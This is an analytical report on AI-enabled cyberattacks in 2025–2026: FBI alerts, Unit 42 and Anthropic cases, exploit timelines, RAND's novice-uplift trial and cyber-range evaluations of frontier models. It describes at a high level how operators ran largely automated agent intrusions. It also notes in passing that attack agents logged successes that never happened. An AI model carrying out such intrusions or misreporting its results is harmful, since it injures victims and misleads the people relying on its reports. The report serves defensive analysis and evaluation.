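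Still, some tasks came with information that somebody must have collected earlier. The instructions for one target, a supplier of semiconductor equipment, included details of its remote-access systems and shared passwords. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports that operators could also step in while an operation was running.

The consequences were serious for some victims. Cairn's logs recorded access to more than a million members' records at a US teachers' union. The attackers also overwrote a live ballot document at an organisation that sets industry standards. Unit 42 attributed these successes to familiar failings, such as weak passwords and missing checks, and concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity.

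The number of successful operations among the 25 is unknown because Unit 42 could not match every operation to a target. Some organisations may have faced several attempts, so dividing 10 by 19 does not give Cairn's success rate. The logs also do not show that the attackers copied every record they could reach.

The researchers thought one person or a small team was responsible and had "moderate confidence" that the purpose was to gather intelligence for China. The language of the instructions and the choice of targets supported that view, but the evidence did not confirm that the Chinese government was involved.

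### The FBI's alerts of 13 November and 5 December

The FBI's first alert covered only ARTEX, which the agency described as "large language model (LLM)-driven". Large language models are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude. The FBI wrote that various attackers had used ARTEX against ten industries since at least August, and that some intrusions had gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

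The second alert, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" and campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, not the hypothetical system far more capable than any human that many people call "superintelligence". *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order by President Trump directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The November alert, which concerns the same technology, already contained the phrase "super intelligence (SI) agents" alongside the older wording.

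The FBI's first warning covered one tool, while its second covered a whole class of frameworks and added law enforcement to the list of targets. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which compares the two warnings, stresses that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

The alerts are stronger evidence than another company's blog post, because the FBI receives reports from victims who tell nobody else. The December alert cites such reports and the bureau's own investigations as its basis for distinguishing ARTEX from other tools. But the alerts are not fully independent of the companies. The November alert gives references for many of its claims, including the three-hour figure, and Greig notes that it cites research by the security firm Censys. A company's finding and the FBI's repetition of it therefore count as one piece of evidence.

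Neither alert was about the widespread technical failures in the United States that November, which hit Microsoft's services, several banks and, for some hours, air traffic. The FBI issued its first warning during the outages, so people connected the two. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence that ARTEX had caused any of them. Technical faults explained several of the outages.

### How autonomous were the attacks?

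The policy institute IAPS calls an attack "autonomous" only if it goes beyond people directing an operation with AI's help. Many of the publicly reported attacks fall between AI-assisted and autonomous, because people set up the operations but the agents then worked alone for hours.

In every case where investigators could see how targets were chosen, people chose them. In Anthropic's case the attackers entered the targets, Cairn's operators typed them in, and in CrowdStrike's case an espionage group kept them in files. In the campaign against online shops, software compiled much of the target list, but a person decided what kind of site to include. DIVD's case is harder to judge because the public account covers what the agent did but not who started it.

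Human supervision varied much more. Anthropic describes people approving an attack at a few set points. The espionage group's operator seems to have been more involved, sending instructions and supplying stolen keys. Many of Cairn's operations needed only an opening instruction. Human involvement did not fall steadily over time. The campaign of October 2026 involved more detailed direction than the one Anthropic had described a year earlier, yet it reached more than six times as many targets.

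The human share of the work matters because it limits an attacker's reach. If people do a fifth of the work of each intrusion, one operator can run about five in the time one would take by hand, and if they do a tenth, about ten. If the espionage group's operator spent half an hour on each of 200 organisations, the total would be 100 hours, or about nine hours a day for 11 days, which one diligent person could manage. An attacker can therefore target hundreds of organisations without automating the whole attack. Halving the attention each target needs would double the number the same person could handle, so even small gains in reliability could add a lot of reach.

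Much less is known about who used the results. Anthropic found signs that its attackers had passed their access on to other teams. OODA Loop's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransom attack, handled by Unit 42, in which agents broke into a company's network and a human attacker negotiated. The investigators thought the intrusion would have taken human teams about two weeks. Some of what they know about the AI came from the attacker, who said while negotiating that advanced models and specialised frameworks had done the work. That part deserves some suspicion, because an extortionist has reason to sound formidable.

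On this evidence, the FBI's phrase "largely automated" describes these attacks better than "autonomous". Agents now search, try approaches and adapt for hours unaided, but a person still decides whom to attack and why.

### What the public record cannot show

Each company in this section sees only part of what attackers do. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but not what they do with other models. CrowdStrike knows most about the networks where customers have installed its software, and Bot Mutiny notes that the espionage group told its agents to look for machines without it. That detail is useful to defenders, but it also helps CrowdStrike advertise its software. As of early November, no government or victim had publicly confirmed CrowdStrike's account of that campaign.

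Several competing firms have described the same frameworks, though each would gain from exposing a rival's mistake. On 16 November, the Google Threat Intelligence Group also concluded in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that attacks using agents had crossed "a significant threshold". This agreement is good evidence that such attacks are real and more common than a year ago, but much weaker evidence for any particular number, because none of these firms has a commercial interest in making the threat look small.

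Their counts also use different units. Kapko reports that CrowdStrike saw about 45 "agentic adversary attacks" in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. CrowdStrike can't be counting targeted organisations, since a single campaign that October targeted more than 200. If it is counting campaigns or intrusions, the near tripling could partly reflect better detection. Adding these figures to Unit 42's 25 operations or the FBI's 2,250 customer environments would be meaningless.

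A government could collect fuller figures, because victims report to it whichever security company they use. But US authorities have not yet published a total. In December, the FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend US government networks, said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but gave no figure. The alerts also do not include the number of similar attacks that happened without AI, so they cannot be used to work out what share of intrusions now involves agents.

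Logs that agents write themselves can also be inaccurate. Anthropic found that Claude had reported successes that never happened. The files investigators recover from an attack framework are partly a model's description of its own work, and investigators who can't check that description against the victim's systems may repeat its exaggerations. Some counts of successful intrusions could therefore be too high.

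Investigators, however, often find cases through attackers' mistakes. The July attacker's agent exposed its own files, the thieves in South Korea left their directories open, and the espionage group's controller leaked its transcripts. An attacker who avoided such mistakes, and whose agents worked quietly, would be much less likely to appear in these reports. Investigators therefore know most about careless attackers, who may have used agents differently from careful ones.

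## How much time do defenders have?

Some intrusions with ARTEX reached privileged access in under three hours. Whether defenders can stop intrusions that fast depends on several delays that security companies measure separately.

Suppose the maker of a dental clinic's booking software announces a flaw on 1 March and releases a patch, a corrected version, the same day. Somebody first uses the flaw in an attack on 6 March, so the time to exploit is 5 days. At 2 a.m. on 20 March, an intruder uses the flaw to get into the clinic's systems and moves to a second machine 29 minutes later. Those 29 minutes are the breakout time. The clinic's technician notices the intruder on 3 April, after a dwell time of 14 days. The clinic installs the patch on 10 April, 40 days after its release. This fixes the flaw but does not remove anyone already inside.

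### Inside the network

The 29 minutes and the 14 days in this example are real averages. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* gives 29 minutes as the average breakout time for criminals in 2025, excluding espionage, and 27 seconds as the fastest. It describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes for that year. An analyst who takes half an hour to open an alert will often find the intruder already on a second machine, unless software has automatically cut off the first.

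The median dwell time, the time from entry to detection, rose from 11 days to 14 even as criminals spread faster, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The report draws on more than 500,000 hours of breach investigations that Mandiant, which belongs to Google, carried out for clients in 2025.

Mandiant attributes the rise largely to the mix of cases. Spies try to stay hidden, as do North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities, and the median dwell time for both was 122 days. A short dwell time is not always good news, because ransomware attackers reveal themselves when they demand money. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attacker.

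In some attacks, one criminal group breaks in and another takes over. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It attributes the drop to the first group often installing the second group's tools during the break-in, instead of selling its access later on underground markets as it used to. That explanation doesn't depend on AI. The pattern appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

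### Six hours from plan to theft

The Google Threat Intelligence Group described a case on 8 September 2026 that shows more directly how AI can save an attacker time. In the second quarter of the year, an attacker who apparently wanted money broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, the rented computers that ran its systems. The attacker then planned, built and ran a mass theft of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours.

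According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions for agents. The agents looked for vulnerable systems, collected thousands of third-party credentials and dealt with technical problems as they arose. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) explains that the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the hijacked organisation's own addresses.

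A six-hour operation can start and finish overnight, so a company that reviewed its records every morning could have missed all of it while it was happening. People whose credentials were stolen may have had longer to respond, since they could change their passwords before anyone used them, but only if somebody told them about the theft.

The six hours also include preparation, which breakout time and dwell time leave out. An attacker who needs a week to write and test tools usually does this where defenders can't see it, and the victim may fix the weakness during that week. When agents do the same work in an afternoon, defenders lose most of that time, and their own measurements don't show the loss.

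### How long repairs take

Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) puts the sample at more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, and for the first time in the report's history this was more common than using stolen passwords.

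The median time to install a patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) by Tenable, which supplied some of the data. Organisations fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers have already used. If the median covered every flaw on that list, at least half would have been fixed by day 43. The median therefore probably covers only the flaws that organisations fixed, and the typical flaw stays open for longer.

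Other ways of counting produce different repair times. The research firm Cyentia found a mean of about 70 days and a median of 20 in the same set of repaired flaws, because a few very slow repairs pull up the mean. The credit-rating company Moody's put the median for flaws already used in attacks at 87 days, twice Verizon's figure (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

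Slow patching does more harm when exploits, the working methods of attacking a flaw, arrive early. Suppose organisations fix half of the remaining unpatched systems every 30 days. The share still exposed after *t* days is then

0.5^(*t*/30).

If defenders patch at the same speed, about 89% of systems are still exposed when an exploit appears on day 5, compared with about 40% when it appears on day 40.

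If exploits arrive eight times sooner, organisations would have to patch eight times faster to keep exposure at 40%, fixing half of the remaining systems every 3.75 days. Doubling their pace would only lower the share of systems exposed on day 5 from 89% to 79%. If attackers have an exploit before the patch exists, every system is exposed at least until the patch comes out, however quickly organisations patch.

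Real patching is less regular than this. Careful organisations fix internet-facing systems first, while forgotten machines may stay unpatched for years. Attackers also won't reach every exposed system, although agents make it easier to try.

In one campaign, on 31 August 2026, a single operator set a few hundred agents to work on two flaws in print-management software that had become public four days earlier. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article for the investment firm a16z, reports that the agents wrote the exploits and broke into a first victim in under four hours. When the full campaign started the next morning, it breached 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

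### Why estimates of time to exploit disagree

It is hard to say whether five days is typical, because the published averages differ enormously. Mandiant's fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 in 2023 and an estimated −7 in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began before a patch was available. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, quotes medians of 771 days for 2018 and 84 for 2021 from Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard created by Sysdig's security chief Sergej Epp. A wiki entry on the project, *Zero Day Clock*, gives nine hours for 2026. Cogent Research found that the time fell from 125.3 days in January 2025 to half a day in April 2026, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Time Drops from 125 Days to 12 Hours*.

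One reason is that the researchers start counting from different events. In October 2026, details of two flaws in the programming language PHP leaked early. Ezra and Zhang report that attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers four days before the official disclosure and 12 hours before the fix. The time to exploit is therefore minus four days if counted from the disclosure, or minus half a day if counted from the fix. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* counts from the public release of proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw can be exploited. For flaws with such code, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release.

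Defenders' time may start running out even before a flaw is disclosed. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose own agents found a flaw before the public patch, with only a rough idea of what it was about. Open-source developers usually keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, but secrecy is much less useful if a rumour is enough for an agent to find the flaw.

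Researchers also measure up to different events. Cogent measures the time it takes to develop an exploit, while Mandiant measures the time until a real attack. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, criticizes the dashboard for not defining its terms clearly enough to distinguish a demonstration exploit from one that works reliably. According to *Zero Day Clock*, the dashboard includes only flaws with confirmed exploitation, about 1.5% of all those published, so its averages show only how quickly attackers use the flaws they choose to exploit.

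A mean can also differ from the typical case. Suppose attackers first exploit three flaws 60 days before the patch and seven others 16 days after it. The mean is about −7 days, the same as Mandiant's figure for 2025, yet defenders had more than two weeks to patch seven of the ten flaws. The blog post *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) treats Mandiant's figure as a median, which would mean that attacks came before the patch for at least half of the flaws. Mandiant calls it a mean, which does not support that conclusion.

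Poor records inflate the older figures. Jericho points out that almost nobody kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018. For flaws on the US government's list, which began years later, the dashboard uses the listing date as the date of exploitation. A flaw that attackers used within a week in 2018 could therefore be recorded as taking years to exploit, which may explain part of the 771 days.

The newest figures have the opposite problem, because they leave out attacks that have not happened yet. Suppose that every year attackers use half of the flaws 20 days before a patch and the other half 400 days after one. The true mean is 190 days. A researcher who checks 100 days after the patches sees only the early attacks and reports a mean of −20 days, although attackers have not changed their behavior. The security company StackHawk (2026) acknowledges this bias but argues that it "can only pull a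 number toward zero". In this example, it pulls the mean below zero because some attacks come before the patch.

Counting attacks within a fixed period avoids this problem, as long as the whole period has passed. StackHawk cites an older Google analysis of flaws that attackers exploited after disclosure. Attackers exploited 12% of these flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. By these figures, which are more useful to a defender than a single average, exploitation on day 5 was early but not rare.

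### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Some of the decline came too early for AI to be a likely cause. Mandiant's average had fallen from 63 days to 32 by 2021–22, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. CrowdStrike writes that the rush to exploit newly published flaws predates the most capable AI models, though it expects those models to shorten the time further. Verizon's researchers thought the rise in breaches through software flaws had more to do with patching backlogs than with AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

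Kutscher (2026), who leads Mandiant's consulting arm, writes in *M-Trends 2026* that the company does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". Most successful intrusions still began with ordinary human and organisational failures. His judgement and Verizon's are based on incidents from before 2026, so we can learn little from them about the large agent campaigns that followed.

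CrowdStrike's press release for the *2026 Global Threat Report* attributes more to AI, linking the shorter breakout time to it and reporting an 89% rise in attacks by groups that use it. That count would rise if existing groups adopted AI, even if they attacked no faster or more often. The release also says attackers exploited 42% of flaws before disclosure, but the company's blog post describes a 42% year-over-year increase in such cases, and the blog's version seems likelier.

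SafeBreach's *AI & The Vulnerability Lifecycle* (2026) shows no clear upward trend in zero-days, flaws that attackers use before the software's maker knows about them. It counts 84 in 2021, 80 in 2022, 98 in 2023, 76 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. But Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google counted 141 newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, which is about two-thirds more per month. Google attributes the increase mainly to the rapid use of high-risk flaws, not to a surge in zero-days.

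AI may well have helped with this, because a model can analyze a patch and identify the flaw it fixes. Google's researchers call it "possible" that attackers find analyzing patches easier than looking for new flaws. But monthly disclosures also doubled between January and August, so attackers had many more flaws to choose from. AI may also have contributed to that increase by helping people find flaws to report.

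Bengio and colleagues gave better detection as a possible reason for the rise in recorded attacks, and it can also make attackers look faster. Without Amazon's decoys, the first known attack on the PHP flaws might have been dated later. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had apparently contributed to the increase in rapid exploitation between 2024 and 2025, but was probably secondary to other causes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms had probably increased, but that public data could not show by how much.

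Separating the causes would require records of individual intrusions that show whether the attacker used AI, at which stage, and when each stage began and ended. Suppose the average breakout time falls from 40 minutes to 20, and half of the later intrusions involve AI. Suppose also that the intrusions with AI average 16 minutes and the rest average 24. Attackers without AI are then 16 minutes faster than the earlier average. If AI users had been no faster than the others, the average would still have fallen to 24, so AI accounts for only 4 of the 20 minutes.

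Even that comparison could mislead, because the groups that adopt AI may have been faster to begin with. It would help to follow the same groups before and after they adopt it. CrowdStrike may have suitable records for the espionage group that took up ARTEX, because it had watched the group since 2021. To rule out better detection as an explanation, researchers could compare attacks on decoy servers that stay the same from year to year. They would also need a separate category for cases where AI use is unknown, or attackers who hide it would be counted as working without it.

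## Can a beginner with AI do what an expert does?

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a randomised trial from RAND to measure how much AI helps people below expert level break into computers. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had AI. Because the participants were assigned at random, a clear difference between the groups would come from the AI rather than from the kind of person who adopts it. Researchers who study real intrusions can't choose which attackers use AI, so they lack this control.

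### RAND's trial

The participants worked on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a person breaks into a practice system and proves it by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each of the three attack chains was a complete practice intrusion made up of a series of questions. The work involved operating networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and using software flaws. Some participants were novices, and others were technical people, a few with some background in security. They had eight hours, and those with AI used the leading models of 2025 as chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

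On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues report that the uplift in completing whole chains was generally not statistically significant, meaning chance alone could plausibly have produced differences of that size.

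AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to supply some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved performance at every step. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), which followed novices entering capture-the-flag contests over time, also found that AI agents made it easier to start by providing structure and orientation. In an intrusion, a good start achieves little if the attacker gets stuck at the next stage. But a novice who keeps going after the first day may learn the rest over several months, which an eight-hour trial can't measure.

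The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models as companies sold them, which may be smaller than the uplift from the same models without safeguards.

### How a trial can miss a real effect

Suppose that 40 novices have AI, another 40 don't, and about half of each group finishes. Even if AI makes no difference, the two groups will rarely finish in equal numbers, because one will happen to contain more able people. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

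1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/40) ≈ 0.22,

or 22 percentage points. An observed gain of 18 points would then be compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40. RAND's groups were probably about this size, since 157 people divided evenly by skill and by access to AI would make four groups of about 39.

If AI did raise novices' completion rate by 18 points, a trial with 40 people per group would produce a statistically significant result only about 37% of the time. To reach the usual target of 80%, researchers would need about 120 people per group, or 480 in total to test two skill levels with and without AI. The margin of error also depends on how many people succeed. If 10% of novices finished without AI and 28% with it, the margin for groups of 40 would be about 17 points, and the 18-point gain would just exceed it.

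The evidence that AI helped novices more than technical participants is weaker still. Their gains differed by 13 points, but with only 40 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on that difference is about 31 points. Aguirre and colleagues say only that the result may reflect the "skill-levelling" found in other studies, and the data don't justify a stronger claim.

Adding participants would have helped less on the hard chains, where a novice who almost reached the flag with AI's help counts as a failure, just like one who gave up after ten minutes. A small group could also easily miss a low success rate. If 7% of novices could finish with AI, a group of 40 would include none of them about one time in twenty, yet 7% of a large number of would-be attackers is a lot of people. The same difficulty has arisen in biology, where *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance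 in Biology* found that only 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the whole laboratory workflow.

In RAND's trial, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both figures also exclude everyone who failed. Suppose ten novices finish without AI, in three hours on average. With AI, those ten would need one hour, and seven weaker novices would also finish, in three hours. The average with AI is then about 1.8 hours, so AI appears to make people 1.6 times faster although it tripled the speed of the original ten. If something like this happened in the trial, the 2.2 figure understates how much AI sped up novices.

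A study needs fewer people if it tests everyone twice, because comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation in talent. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking systems. They spent an hour on one challenge with a search engine, then an hour on another with a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. But everyone had AI in the second hour, so practice could have made it look more useful, and tiredness less useful.

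Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges, in which about 73% of 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one, compared with 46% of 958 teams without them. The margin of error on that 27-point difference is about 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the teams chose whether to use AI, and those that had already set up agents may have been keener or better prepared, which a large sample doesn't correct for.

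Reports of the same contest even disagree about who gained most from AI. According to Help Net Security, lower-ranked teams saw the largest increase in the share of challenges solved. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that AI users completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. These findings can both be true, because a weak team that solves two challenges instead of none has gained a new ability, while a strong team that would have solved most of them anyway mainly saves time.

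### The retest with agents

By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, even the newest models in it were about nine months old, so the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that nearly all the human participants had failed to solve. Model use cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

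Both the models and the way people used them had changed. Participants in the trial had done the work by hand, on a chatbot's advice, but now an agent did it.

The ability to recover from mistakes makes a large difference in a long task. Suppose an intrusion takes 30 steps, and a beginner following a chatbot's advice gets each one right 95% of the time but can't recover from a mistake. The beginner's chance of finishing is 0.95^30, or about 21%. An agent that makes just as many mistakes but recovers from nine in ten of them has an effective success rate of 99.5% per step, and finishes about 86% of the time.

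In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* still held that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. According to TechInformed, the failures behind that judgement included issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of what had already happened and being unable to recover from simple errors. RAND's retest, which reflects models available in April, suggests that these failures had largely stopped mattering on practice systems of this kind.

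The two RAND studies can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from using an agent. Researchers could find out by running the 2025 models as agents and letting people use the 2026 models only as chatbots. If the 2025 models succeeded as agents, they already had the necessary knowledge and the beginners had failed to apply it, whereas success with the 2026 chatbots would mean that better advice was enough. The answer would help companies decide which products to restrict, because they can withhold an agent and still offer the chatbot.

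In the retest, Sperisen and colleagues saw a model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. They rightly treat this as a warning about real systems that nobody has fully cleaned up after an intrusion. But it also means that this model's time and cost are a poor guide to how it would have done on an untouched system.

The retest had no new human participants. Sperisen and colleagues infer from the simplicity of the prompts that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is probably true for many people, but the person using the agent was a researcher who knew that each challenge had a solution and could recognise when a process had stopped responding. A beginner might give up after a refusal, mistake a crash for slow progress or believe the agent when it wrongly reports success.

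A trial to check this could be quite small. Weak uplift takes hundreds of people to detect, but the retest suggests an effect so large that a single classroom of volunteers would be enough. If nine of ten beginners with an agent finished a hard chain and none of ten without AI did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners to identify the problems of running such trials. Its remedies include standard task libraries and careful records of the version of everything used in a trial. With both, researchers could repeat a trial whenever the models change, as RAND did without human participants.

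### How long a task can models complete?

The AI Security Institute tests models without human participants and has a larger set of tasks. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that staff timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

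In November 2025, the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*),

which is about 2.8 for the first estimate and 5.9 for the second. Two models then beat both trends, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

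After that, the tasks were too easy to measure further progress. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though the institute limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep its results comparable with those of older models. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that nobody could calculate a time horizon.

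Practice networks, known as cyber ranges, are a harder test because the model has to link many steps together. One of the institute's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. No model had completed Cooling Tower when Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* appeared. Soon afterwards, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

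The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy, a much harder range. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way through. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs without human help, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never solved it.

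Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline come from the fastest run, which cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost less than a day of work by Dana, the invented thief of dental records, who values her time at $200 a day.

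Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that the model always succeeds. A model that solved the range 78% of the time would still succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty. The difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to an attacker who can tolerate frequent failures.

These hours are the time the model took. They are not a time horizon, which is based on how long human experts need, and nobody has published that figure for Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months spent building the range are not comparable to the model's five hours, because building a test is a different task from passing it.

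### What practice networks leave out

In July, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy partly fixed this by adding automated controls, but it still had no security team watching. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would usually overlap with someone's working day. On a real network, a technician might notice the intruder, cut off the machine and change the passwords, forcing the model to start again against people who now expected it.

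Models appear to be weaker at evading detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results for separate skills. The model's average success was 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. In evasion it was 52%, against 51% for the older model. Whatever made the newer model better at breaking in apparently did little to help it stay hidden, a skill that ranges without defenders don't test.

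Irregular also saw no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets", although the same model solved Zero Energy every time. The two evaluators may have meant different things by a hardened target. A misconfiguration in Zero Energy also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. According to Thesis9, the models had no login details but effectively started with a foothold. The results are therefore much better evidence about moving through a well-run network than about getting into one. The institute plans to test the two separately in the next version of the range.

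Other limits could have made the test too hard. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up or download tools. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in and no employees to trick. The institute regards the result as the minimum the models can do. It also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a member of the public using the same model would face refusals that the institute's staff did not.

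Sperisen and colleagues want future evaluations to include defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. That would be expensive, and the results would depend on how good the defenders were. The same model might succeed against a tired night shift but fail against a specialist team. Both results would be useful, but evaluators would have to describe the defenders as carefully as they now describe the model.

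### Is skill still the barrier?

Security planners have long assumed that sophisticated attacks need rare expertise and a lot of time, so few people can carry them out. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this attacker scarcity. The newest models weaken that assumption. OpenAI has two tests for "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, and a model meets one of them if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target "given only a high level desired goal". The user's expertise is not part of the definition. OpenAI judges that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached this level, and the AI Security Institute considers the Zero Energy results consistent with that.

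If the user only has to name a goal, the software supplies the necessary skill. The person still needs access to a capable model, some money, and the willingness to commit a crime. Leo, Dana's inexperienced cousin, needed twenty days and a step-by-step guide to attack one dental clinic. If the clinic's network resembles RAND's practice systems, with known flaws and nobody watching, he may now need only an afternoon and a few dollars. Anthropic has found that work across the whole chain of an attack is no longer limited to the most technically sophisticated people who misuse its models.

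Leo still lacks other knowledge that Dana has. He may not know which clinic is worth attacking, how to tell whether the agent has really found patient records, or how to sell them without being caught. None of the tests on practice networks measures any of this, because the evaluator picks the target, the flag proves success, and there is no risk of arrest. An agent could advise him on all of it, but a wrong answer that would only mean another attempt on a practice network could send him to prison in a real attack.

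Whether skill still matters also depends on whom the beginner is compared with. On RAND's challenges, a beginner with a 2026 agent can probably outperform a technically trained person with a 2025 chatbot. But Dana can use the same agent, and she will notice sooner when it is making no progress. She can also supply what it lacks, as the operator with the stolen keys did in the October espionage campaign. The contest results also suggest that expertise keeps some of its value, since elite teams roughly quadrupled their output. A beginner may therefore reach the level experts used to work at but remain well behind today's experts.

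The remaining gap between beginners and experts matters little to a clinic with an unpatched server, because a beginner's agent is already good enough to break in. It matters more to a bank with a security team on duty all night, because the attacker has to adapt as the team responds. No published trial has yet tested beginners and experts, both using agents, against such a team.

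## Are real offenders becoming more capable?

Trials and model evaluations show what volunteers and professional testers can do with AI, but criminals may use it less well or not at all. Evidence about offenders comes mainly from AI companies' records of banned users and from criminal forums. In 2026, researchers drew very different conclusions from these two sources.

### The accounts Anthropic banned

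In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned others during the year, but the study includes only those with enough detail to show what the user had been doing. The researchers matched each user's actions to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave them 13,873 observations.

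Most of these people used AI to prepare attacks. In 560 cases (67.3%), they used it to write malicious software, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement through a victim's network. The balance shifted slightly between the first and second halves of the year, as use of AI to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

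### How the risk score works

Each account received a score from 0 to 100:

score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30).

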